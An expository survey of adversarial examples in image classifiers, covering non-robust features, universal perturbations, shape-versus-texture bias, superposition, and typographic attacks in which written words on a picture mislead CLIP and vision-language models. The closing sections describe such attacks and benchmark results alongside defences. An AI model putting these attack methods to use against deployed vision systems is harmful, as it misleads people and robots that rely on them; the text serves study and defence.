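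Nakkiran showed that some perturbations carry no such information. He searched for perturbations that fooled one network but not others. When he relabelled the altered pictures and trained a new network on them, it did not learn to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that they never claimed to explain every adversarial example, and that a network which relies on fragile patterns will be vulnerable whether or not it has other weaknesses. Nakkiran's result also fits their account of transfer, since a perturbation that uses no shared patterns should not fool other networks.

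*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls perturbations of Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs", because they move an image across the boundary between two categories without adding or removing any feature of the data. The relabelling experiment can't show whether a particular perturbation, such as the panda's, is a bug, because it tests a whole collection at once. A network could reach 43.7% accuracy even if many of the perturbations were useless for training.

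In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether fragile, non-robust features are still useful when a network learns without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches of a picture or by matching two altered copies of it. Robust features remained useful under these methods, but non-robust features did poorly. The researchers concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to training with labels. They also found that networks trained normally on the robustified pictures had little resistance to AutoAttack, so removing non-robust features from the data may protect a network less than the original tests suggested.

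Supporters of the original account can answer that its definition of "useful" only requires a pattern to correlate with the label. A network learning to match a photograph with a cropped and recoloured copy gains little by keeping a faint pattern that those changes disturb, even if the pattern predicts "truck" very well. With this answer, supporters can keep the definition, but they have to give up the stronger idea that these patterns are properties of trucks that any good learner would pick up.

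### One pattern for many photographs

The perturbations described so far were each made for one picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2017) reports single patterns that change the label a network gives to most photographs. The program that finds such a pattern goes through a set of photographs one by one. If the current pattern does not yet change a photograph's label, the program finds the smallest addition that does, adds it to the pattern and scales the result back to the size limit. It repeats this until the pattern changes the labels of enough photographs in the set.

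The patterns, limited to 10 brightness steps out of 255, changed the labels of between 78% and 94% of new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. A pattern computed for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels given by each of the other networks tested. The networks assigned a large share of the altered photographs to a few of the thousand categories, whatever the photographs showed.

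Zhang and colleagues (2020) explained this by treating the pattern as what the network recognises. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, they compared a network's logits for a photograph, for the pattern alone and for the two added together. The logits for the sum followed those for the pattern much more closely than those for the photograph, so the photograph acted more like background noise. On this account, a universal perturbation is close to a fooling image laid faintly over a photograph.

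A network can respond very strongly to a pattern that would rarely help it classify a real photograph. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park et al., 2021) reports that universal perturbations contain much less information that helps a new network classify ordinary photographs than perturbations made for individual pictures do.

### Whether people respond to the same patterns

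If the fragile patterns predict what a photograph shows, people might use them too without knowing it. Zhou and Firestone's results are weak evidence for this, since the people they tested may have been guessing. A better test would measure whether a perturbation changes what people say about a photograph when nobody asks them to think like a machine.

Elsayed and colleagues (2018) ran such a test in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed perturbations that fooled several networks at once, then showed people the altered photographs for about a fifteenth of a second and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes when the perturbation favoured the wrong category than when the same perturbation was upside down, which is a good control because it hides just as much of the photograph. In another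 condition, the photograph belonged to neither category, and people still tended to choose the one that the perturbation favoured.

The changes could be as large as 32 brightness steps, which can add visible edges or textures. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran et al., 2023) therefore used smaller changes and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of a photograph and chose which looked more like, for example, a cat. They picked the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps. The effect was small, and participants would not have called the picture a cat if they had been free to give any answer. People seem to be slightly sensitive to some of the patterns that largely decide a network's answer.

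Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, used adversarially trained networks to find modest image changes that often made people report a different category. Changes of the same size computed with ordinary networks had little effect. We would expect this if adversarial training removes the patterns that people barely use and leaves those that people and networks share.

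### Texture and shape

People can see textures, unlike non-robust features, but networks may give textures a different weight than people do. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, and an ordinary ResNet-50 chose it about 22% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture.

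Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, had reached a related conclusion using silhouettes filled with the texture of other objects. Shape played some part in how a network classified artefacts such as tools, but little or none for animals. They also rearranged the parts of silhouettes, which cut people's accuracy to 28% but left the network's answers unchanged. When they made the outlines locally jagged instead, people had no trouble but the network failed. The network was using short pieces of outline, and it mattered little how they fitted together.

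A network's choice between shape and texture is a poor measure of how well it recognises either. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) makes this objection, and the results of *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* illustrate it. That study used pictures with conflicting shapes and textures and no shading to indicate depth. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

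| | Correct by shape | Correct by texture | Shape as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks | 35% | 27% | 56% |
| People | 87% | 56% | 61% |

In the last column, people and networks are almost equally biased towards shape, but people recognised shapes two and a half times as often as the networks did. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers told people whether to judge shape or texture but read both answers from the networks' probabilities. Even so, people's accuracy on shape alone was higher than the networks' shape and texture accuracies combined.

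The visual anagrams study measures shape recognition directly. Each pair of pictures arranges the same pieces to show two different objects, and a network gets credit only if it recognises both. Because the pieces are the same, a network can't tell the pictures apart by local texture. The study tested 86 networks, and some recent transformers did far better than standard convolutional networks.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead removes one kind of information at a time and measures how much accuracy falls. By this test, convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape, such as short edges and small parts, rather than on texture. That contradicts Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion but fits the experiment with rearranged silhouettes. In the same study, networks trained on medical or satellite images depended on different cues from those trained on everyday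 photographs, so the bias comes at least partly from the training data.

Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, argues that the bias comes from the design of convolutional networks and that more data will not fix it. But *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports nearly human levels of shape bias after changing only how the training pictures look over time, to mimic how a child's eyesight develops. If so, the design does not determine which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict. Kayyam could still be right that these networks are bad at combining parts into a whole, because the conflict test does not measure that ability.

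Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published the largest recent comparison of people and networks in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and tested people and more than 200 networks. Some pictures were black silhouettes, some showed only a texture, such as fur, and others filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its details but removed the usual outline. No network matched the human pattern of results in all conditions, and all the networks did worse than people on the silhouettes.

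Rhein-Zeitung's report on the study (2026) mentions cats classified as "crossword puzzle", one of ImageNet's thousand categories. That would be an understandable label for rows of small cats if the classifier can only output categories on its list.

In *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, Voss (2026) presents the shortfall as a structural problem that more data would not solve, but also gives training on large collections of photographs as the leading explanation. These claims are hard to reconcile. The weakness is unlikely to belong to one design, since 200 networks were tested, but many of them could share it because they learned from similar photographs.

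### Artefacts that can still support prediction

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, argues that some of the patterns may be artefacts, a third option besides "bug" and "feature". Artefacts arise from the way a system records or processes the world. Lens flare is an example. A viewer could mistake the bright circles in a photograph for objects in the scene, but someone who knows how lenses work can use them to tell where the sun was.

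A network might use such a pattern without having that knowledge. Suppose that most photographs of ships in a dataset come from cameras with long lenses, and most photographs of cats come from phones. The two kinds of camera leave different traces in the pixels. A network could learn to treat the traces from the long-lens cameras as evidence for "ship", and a small perturbation could add them to a photograph of a cat. These traces would satisfy the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although they have nothing to do with ships.

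The relabelling experiment can't show whether the patterns the second network learned come from the objects or from how people photographed and processed them. Its training and test photographs come from the same collection, so any trace that the cameras or collectors left in one set would be in the other too. High accuracy therefore shows only that the patterns predict the label in that collection. Testing the second network on photographs taken with other cameras and prepared in other ways would help to separate the two explanations, because patterns that belong to the objects should still predict the label there and camera traces should not.

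Buckner argues that even an artefact may be worth keeping once people understand what produces it and when it can be trusted. The traces are reliable evidence for a ship detector that only receives pictures from the same cameras. If the owner replaces the cameras, the detector may start to miss ships or detect them in pictures of cats, without any change to its weights.

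## A network unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts

A network has to store the patterns it learns in a limited number of units, and when patterns share a unit, a detector can fire at the wrong thing. One unit in GoogLeNet, the network that labelled the altered panda a gibbon, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, even when no attacker has altered the image. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call this unit polysemantic in *Zoom In*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

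### What activates the unit

The simplest way to study a unit is to collect the photographs that activate it most. For this unit, those photographs could show that cats and cars both activate it, but not why. A cat's face and the front of a car both have two round, shiny things side by side above a wide opening, so the unit might detect that layout.

Olah and colleagues found good evidence against a shared layout using feature visualization, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image to raise a unit's activity. Whatever appears in the finished image is there because it made the unit more active. The images for this unit showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not something common to all three. A shared pattern too faint for people to recognise could still have escaped notice.

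They also found a case where the network first separates cars from other things and then mixes them again. A unit in one layer detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer has no unit just for cars, and the car signal goes to several units that mainly detect dogs. So the mixing is not simply a failure to tell cars from dogs.

Later layers can still tell cats from cars by comparing several units. Suppose one unit responds to cats and cars, and another to dogs and cars. If only the first is active, the picture shows a cat, and if both are active, it shows a car. Two units can thus signal three things, but a cat beside a dog would activate both units, just as a car does. Olah and colleagues point out that this sharing works as long as the things that share units do not appear together.

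### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this sharing in networks small enough to draw. They treat each feature $i$ as a direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ in a layer, with one entry for each unit. If $a_i$ is how active the feature is, the layer's activity is the sum $\mathbf{h} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i$. To read feature $j$, the next layer multiplies $\mathbf{h}$ by $\mathbf{v}_j$ entry by entry and adds up. If every direction has length one, the result is

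$$\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own activity. The sum is interference, the activity of the other features, each weighted by how much its direction overlaps with $\mathbf{v}_j$. The overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 0 at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, so any further feature must overlap with at least one of them.

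Suppose such a layer stores five features, spaced 72° apart like the corners of a pentagon. Feature 1 has an overlap of 0.31 with its neighbours, features 2 and 5, and −0.81 with features 3 and 4. A detector for feature 1 fires when its readout exceeds 0.4.

| Active features | Readout for feature 1 | Detector | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Fires | Yes |
| 2 | 0.31 | Silent | Yes |
| 5 | 0.31 | Silent | Yes |
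| 2 and 5 | 0.62 | Fires | No, feature 1 is absent |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | Silent | No, feature 1 is present |

The threshold filters out either neighbour alone, but not both together. The directions of the two neighbours, features 2 and 5, add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 1, so the layer's activity is the same as if feature 1 were present at 62% strength. Later layers cannot distinguish the two cases from that activity alone, so a more complex readout would not help.

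Superposition makes units polysemantic. If one of the two units is aligned with feature 1, features 2 and 5 also activate it. But polysemantic units can also arise without superposition, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Suppose a layer of two units stores only two features, at right angles to each other but at 45° to the units. Both features then affect both units, yet each can be read without interference from the other. The cat-and-car unit alone therefore does not show that GoogLeNet stores more features than it has dimensions.

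### Why training tolerates interference

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer units and then reconstruct the list. For a network without any cut-off at zero, they describe the loss as roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1 - \|\mathbf{v}_i\|^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is how much feature $i$ matters to the task. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, since a feature that the network does not store has a direction of length zero. The second is the cost of interference. In such a network, storing more features than there are dimensions never pays.

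A cut-off can reduce this interference. Suppose the network subtracts 0.4 from each readout and replaces negative results with zero. When only one feature is active, an overlap of 0.31 then causes no error, and neither does a negative overlap. Subtracting 0.4 also weakens the correct signal, but the network can compensate by making the directions longer. Interference then causes errors mainly when several features are active together.

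How often unrelated features share units depends on how rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units on five features of differing importance. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

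The detector for feature 1 shows why rarity matters. If the features occur independently and always at full strength, we get:

| How often each feature occurs | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 1 in 10,300 inputs | 99% | 98% |
| 20% of inputs | 1 in 49 inputs | 88% | 76% |

When features are rare, training fits five usable detectors into two units, but the network makes a few mistakes as a result. More training data would not remove these mistakes, because the network would still do better on average by storing the extra features.

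An attacker can raise features 2 and 5 together by following the gradient of the readout for feature 1, and raising each to 0.65 is enough to make the detector fire. In a larger layer, the individual changes can be much smaller. Suppose that 500 other features each overlap with the target by 0.05 or −0.05. An attacker who changes each by 0.02, in whichever direction raises the readout, shifts it by 500 × 0.001, or 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as in the panda example, with features in place of pixels. The perturbation can look like noise because it slightly changes many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

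### Changing superposition in small networks

Elhage and colleagues found that networks with superposition were more than three times as vulnerable to small perturbations as networks without it. Vulnerability closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension. Gorton and Lewis extended this work to networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Because these networks don't classify inputs, they measured vulnerability by how much a perturbation could raise the reconstruction error. The perturbations were a tenth as long as a typical input.

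Gorton and Lewis first varied how rare the features were, training 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Networks trained on rarer features had more superposition and were more vulnerable to attack. Varying rarity also changes the test inputs, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of superposition. They argue that this change should make networks with rare features look less vulnerable, because fewer of their units are active for an attacker to exploit. If so, the experiment understates the effect.

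The second intervention worked in the opposite direction. Gorton and Lewis used adversarial training, with equal weight on ordinary and perturbed inputs, and this reduced the number of features per dimension in networks trained on equally rare features. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much overlap between features as the adversarially trained one.

Vulnerability usually rose with superposition, but it dipped when the networks stored features as opposed pairs. Gorton and Lewis do not explain this dip, but the readout formula may explain it. In a pair, each feature overlaps only with its partner, and negatively. Activating the partner can hide a feature but cannot make it appear, because the cut-off removes negative readouts. In the pentagon, a feature's two neighbours can together make it appear when it is absent.

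Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Robustness therefore depends on which features overlap and in which direction, as well as on how many features a layer stores.

### Measuring superposition with sparse autoencoders

In these small networks, the researchers choose the features themselves and can read their directions from the weights. Nobody has a list of the features in a network trained on photographs. To estimate them, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, give the standard form:

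$$\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \sum_i z_i \mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \|\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{h}'\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activity of the layer, $z_i$ is how strongly the autoencoder uses feature $i$, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the learned direction for that feature. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or using them strongly. Another version keeps the $k$ strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

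A sparse autoencoder usually has several times as many features as the layer has units, so it can give cat faces and car fronts separate directions even if they share a unit. But like superposition, it relies on few features being active at once. If features 2 and 5 in the pentagon are both active, the autoencoder can rebuild the layer's activity perfectly with feature 1 at 0.62. This has a lower sparsity penalty than using features 2 and 5 at full strength, so the autoencoder would identify the wrong feature.

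Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, given different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet photographs. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately when allowed the same number of features per input. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks have less superposition. A layer with more features in superposition should be harder to reconstruct, because more features are active at once and their directions are harder to separate.

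They acknowledge that this loss is only a proxy, but say they cannot think of another change that would lower it. One possible change is that adversarial training confines the activity to fewer dimensions. If the number of features fell in proportion, the activity would be easier to reconstruct even though the number of features per dimension stayed the same.

A low loss also does not guarantee that the autoencoder has found the features the network uses. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

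Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active in the last stage of ResNet18. Ordinary pictures activated 126 on average, and pictures perturbed with PGD activated 351, as we would expect if an attack changes many overlapping features at once. However, pictures perturbed with the one-step gradient sign method activated only 128, so not every attack raises the count substantially.

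Bereska and colleagues used sparse autoencoders differently and got results that conflict with the simple version of the theory. They calculated what share $p_i$ of a layer's total activity belongs to each autoencoder feature, then converted the shares into an effective number of features:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}.$$

Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one feature has 97% and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Their measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of units.

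If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce the number of features a network represents. It often did, by as much as 60%, in networks that had to distinguish ten categories of digits or clothes. But with only two categories, it raised the number up to twofold while making the networks more robust. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it cut the number by up to half in early layers but raised it up to fourfold in later ones. The increase in later layers disappeared when Bereska and colleagues made the network a quarter as wide.

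They conclude that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while a network without spare capacity has to drop some features. This could reconcile their results with Gorton and Lewis's, since separating a thousand ImageNet categories is a hard task for a network as small as ResNet18. Their conclusion still contradicts the claim that robustness always requires less superposition.

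The conflict is not decisive, because $F$ depends on the quality of the autoencoder and does not measure how the features overlap. If the penalty is too weak, a larger autoencoder keeps splitting features into finer ones, much as a coastline measures longer with a shorter ruler. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using $F$ only to compare networks measured in the same way. An adversarially trained network could also store more features but arrange them so that an attacker gains less from their overlaps, as the opposed pairs seem to do.

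### Predicting a perturbation from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues studied the last layer, where each category's weights are the direction that represents evidence for it, so they did not need an autoencoder. They began with an artificial task. Each input is a list of numbers, each number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. A network without cut-offs compresses the input into a few dimensions and computes a logit for each class. Because the rule is exact, the researchers could recompute the correct answer after each perturbation and exclude any that changed it.

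Suppose the attacker wants to turn class $s$ into class $t$. If $\mathbf{W}_e$ contains the weights that compress the input, a perturbation $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ changes the gap between the two logits by $(\mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{w}_s) \cdot \mathbf{W}_e\boldsymbol{\delta}$. For a perturbation of a given length, the change is largest when

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} \propto \mathbf{W}_e^{\top}(\mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{w}_s).$$

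The trained networks encoded and read out the evidence for a class along almost the same direction. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for class $i$ in proportion to $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{w}_s)$, which depends on how class $i$ overlaps with classes $t$ and $s$.

Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1). The table shows the best attack from class 1 to class 2 for two possible directions of class 3.

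| Network | Direction of class 3 | Change to class 1 evidence | Change to class 2 evidence | Change to class 3 evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.71, 0.71) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| B | (0.71, −0.71) | −1 | +1 | −1.41 |

In network B, the evidence changes most for class 3, which is neither the original class nor the target. This change would look arbitrary to someone who did not know the directions.

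The researchers then compared this formula with the perturbations that PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

This match is weaker evidence for interference than it looks. In a network without cut-offs, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits, whether or not any features overlap. PGD follows gradients, so it should find nearly that direction either way.

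Removing the overlaps is a better test. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. With two hidden dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. This supports the researchers' main claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, though they say it is not necessary.

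### Why the same perturbation fools different networks

If attacks exploit overlaps, a perturbation should transfer between networks whose features overlap in the same way. The features in networks A and B overlap differently, and a perturbation of length one computed for B widens the gap between classes 2 and 1 by 2 in B but by only 1 in A. Rotating all the directions in a network together leaves every overlap unchanged, so two networks can have completely different weights and still be open to exactly the same attack.

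Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which features occurred together in the training data. They trained networks from different random starting weights, with seven classes in two dimensions. Training tends to reduce the overlap between features that are often active at the same time, so a stronger pattern of co-occurrence leaves fewer good ways to arrange the features.

| Evidence in the training data | Arrangement of the features | Attacks that transferred |
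|---|---|---|
| Independent for each class | Varies between networks | 5% |
| Occurs together in pairs of classes | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Occurs together in neighbouring classes around a circle | Nearly the same in every network | 98% |

This would explain why networks trained on different photographs of the same things share mistakes. The photographs have similar statistics, so the networks arrange their features similarly. It also predicts that the networks should agree on the wrong label, but Liu and colleagues found that they rarely did when an attacker aimed for a particular label. Large networks may share only part of their arrangement, as in the middle row.

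### Tests on photographs

To test the theory on image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the logits of vision transformers. For each successful attack, they measured how the perturbation changed the logit of every category except the original and the target, then checked whether the overlaps in the last layer predicted those changes. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The table shows the results for the ten CIFAR-10 categories. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 2 steps out of 255.

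| Dimensions before the logits | Average overlap between categories | Correlation of predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predicted the side effects very well in the narrowest networks, and the same trend appeared with other datasets and network designs. But cutting the average overlap to a fifth raised accuracy under attack by only about two percentage points. Accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures did change with width, and Stevinson and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that narrow layers do not simply make networks fragile in general. The small gain under attack also suggests that overlaps in the last layer are not the main reason these classifiers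 are vulnerable, since the widest network would otherwise have been much harder to fool. Interference in earlier layers could still be responsible, but this experiment did not measure it.

A narrow layer can produce overlaps, but so can weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small during training. In transformers without a narrow layer, increasing weight decay twentyfold reduced the number of dimensions that the network mainly used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. At the lowest setting, which the other image experiments also used, overlaps predicted very little about the attacks.

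The shared arrangement of categories can also disappear. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 placed similar categories, such as cats and dogs, close together. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pretrained on millions of other photographs, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and the categories were evenly spaced in an order that varied from run to run. They suggest that the earlier networks shared an arrangement because they had difficulty distinguishing the same categories. If so, shared overlaps in the last layer cannot explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between very accurate networks.

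### Interference and patterns in the data

Ilyas and colleagues argue that classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they learn fragile patterns in the data that really do predict the label. Stevinson and colleagues instead attribute the vulnerability to how the network stores what it has learned, so that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with.

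Each mechanism can make a classifier vulnerable without the other. In the artificial task, every number is reliable evidence for its own class, so the data contain no misleading or fragile patterns. The network becomes vulnerable only when it has too few dimensions. Superposition cannot explain why perturbations easily fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier for 3s and 7s, which was a single weighted sum with no hidden layer to store overlapping features.

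Much of the other evidence fits both accounts. Adversarial training may lower accuracy because it makes a network give up fragile patterns, or because it leaves less room for features of any kind. The relabelling experiment also fits both, since the second network may have learned from overlapping features, as Gorton and Lewis suggest. They consider superposition a possible primary cause of adversarial examples in general. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much it explains in practice, because there were already good theories that did not mention it.

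To settle how much interference contributes, someone would have to change the overlaps throughout a real image classifier, keep its training pictures the same and measure whether it became harder to fool. Gorton and Lewis could not do this in ResNet18, so they changed its robustness instead and estimated how superposition changed. Shi and colleagues, in their survey, reserve the strongest claims about a feature for cases where researchers change the feature itself and measure the effect on behaviour. By that standard, the case for interference is strong in small artificial networks. The closest test in image classifiers so far changed only the last layer, and the networks remained almost as easy to fool.

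## An apple labelled "iPod", and how learned features get their names

The unit that responds to cat faces and car fronts is hard to name because they are unrelated. Other units respond to things that look nothing alike but are clearly related. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes many such units in CLIP, a network that scores how well pictures match text. One unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, photographs of spiders and pictures of the word "spider". By contrast, a GoogLeNet unit that responds to people's faces barely responds to drawn faces or to text.

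Written words in an image can determine how CLIP classifies it. When OpenAI researchers put a handwritten "iPod" note on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

### The object, the word or the topic

CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training on captioned pictures from the internet makes a picture's list similar to its caption's. To classify a picture, a user supplies some category names, and CLIP picks the one whose list is most similar to the picture's. Because CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions rather than to name objects, responding to written words can help with its training task. For example, a picture with "iPod" written on it probably has a caption that mentions iPods.

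To measure how often words in an image change how it is classified, Goh and colleagues pasted a short text in eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then ran the edited photographs through a simple classifier trained on CLIP's activity.

| Pasted text | Target category | Pixels changed | Photographs classified as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
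| shark | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

CLIP must be doing more than matching a written name to the same name on a list, because "meow" and "$$$" are not the names of categories. The researchers found the piggy bank attack by looking for units that seemed sensitive to text. One unit responds to piggy banks and to "price", "cheap" and "$". OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the work, calls it the "finance" unit.

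If we call this unit a piggy bank detector, its response to "$$$" is a false alarm, and if we call it a dollar-sign detector, so is its response to piggy banks. "Finance" covers both, and Goh and colleagues prefer this kind of name. They compare such units to the topic features that language models learn from words that occur together. This account also fits weaker responses, such as a Barack Obama unit's response to Michelle Obama and a "morning" unit's response to breakfast.

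A topic probably describes many of these units best, but it makes errors harder to identify. Someone would have to decide whether breakfast counts as "morning" before calculating a "morning" unit's precision, much as Omnilert would have to define "anything that could be a firearm". Some units don't fit a topic at all. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which share little except their first letters. In a sample of 50 units, Goh and colleagues judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, and could not interpret the other 6%.

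If a unit detects the topic of iPods, it should respond to the note on the apple. The classifier makes the mistake later, when it treats evidence about the topic as evidence about the object. The answer options make this worse, because neither "apple" nor "iPod" fully describes an apple with a note on it. Early users of CLIP reported that wording the options more carefully made such mistakes much less common.

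### Written words in newer models

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 1,162 photographs of an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside "taxi". Each model had to choose between the object and the word, first with the writing visible and then with it covered. Across 99 CLIP-style networks, the handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The table shows one of these networks and several vision-language models.

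| Model | Correct, writing covered | Correct, writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The CLIP network in the first row followed the writing about two thirds of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Both LLaVA models use that same network to process pictures, yet the larger one chose the object in 85% of cases. The CLIP network's activity must therefore have contained considerable evidence about the object, and the larger language model apparently made better use of it. But a 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 did worse than the larger LLaVA, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

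Scores also depend on the training data. With the writing visible, networks of one CLIP design scored between 68% and 92%. Training on one unfiltered collection gave 89%, but only 71% after its makers used OpenAI's CLIP to select the best-matched pictures and captions. Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that the filter passed on CLIP's weakness. It probably favoured pictures with their captions written in them, because CLIP would score those highly.

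The newest model in the comparison dates from May 2025, so these results can't show how often the best models of late 2026 make the same mistake. CLIP-type networks still made it in more recent tests. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) reports that baseline networks classified only 48.31% of ImageNet pictures correctly when a sticker in the middle named a different category. A network that accepts written instructions did better when told to ignore text. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) uses physical stickers to extend the tests to household robots, which may pick up the wrong thing if they misidentify an object.

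*QuISE* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes CLIP's errors on pictures with misleading words to its image encoder mixing written and visual concepts. If the mixing happens in a few places, those could be switched off. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds and suppresses the components most sensitive to writing. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) focus on attention heads, which control how much each patch of a picture contributes to the network's summary of it. They identify the heads that rely most on patches containing text, then stop those heads from passing any patch to the summary. This substantially improved classification of pictures with misleading words, without retraining.

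If "word reader" is the right name for a head, switching the head off should make the network less sensitive to writing. It did, which is better evidence for the name than the head's response to words alone.

### How features get their names

The simplest way to name a unit is to look at the pictures that activate it most and name it after whatever they have in common. Another is to synthesise an image by feature visualization and name the unit after what appears in it. Goh and colleagues combined the two methods, choosing each unit's name after looking at synthesised images and hundreds of other pictures that activated it.

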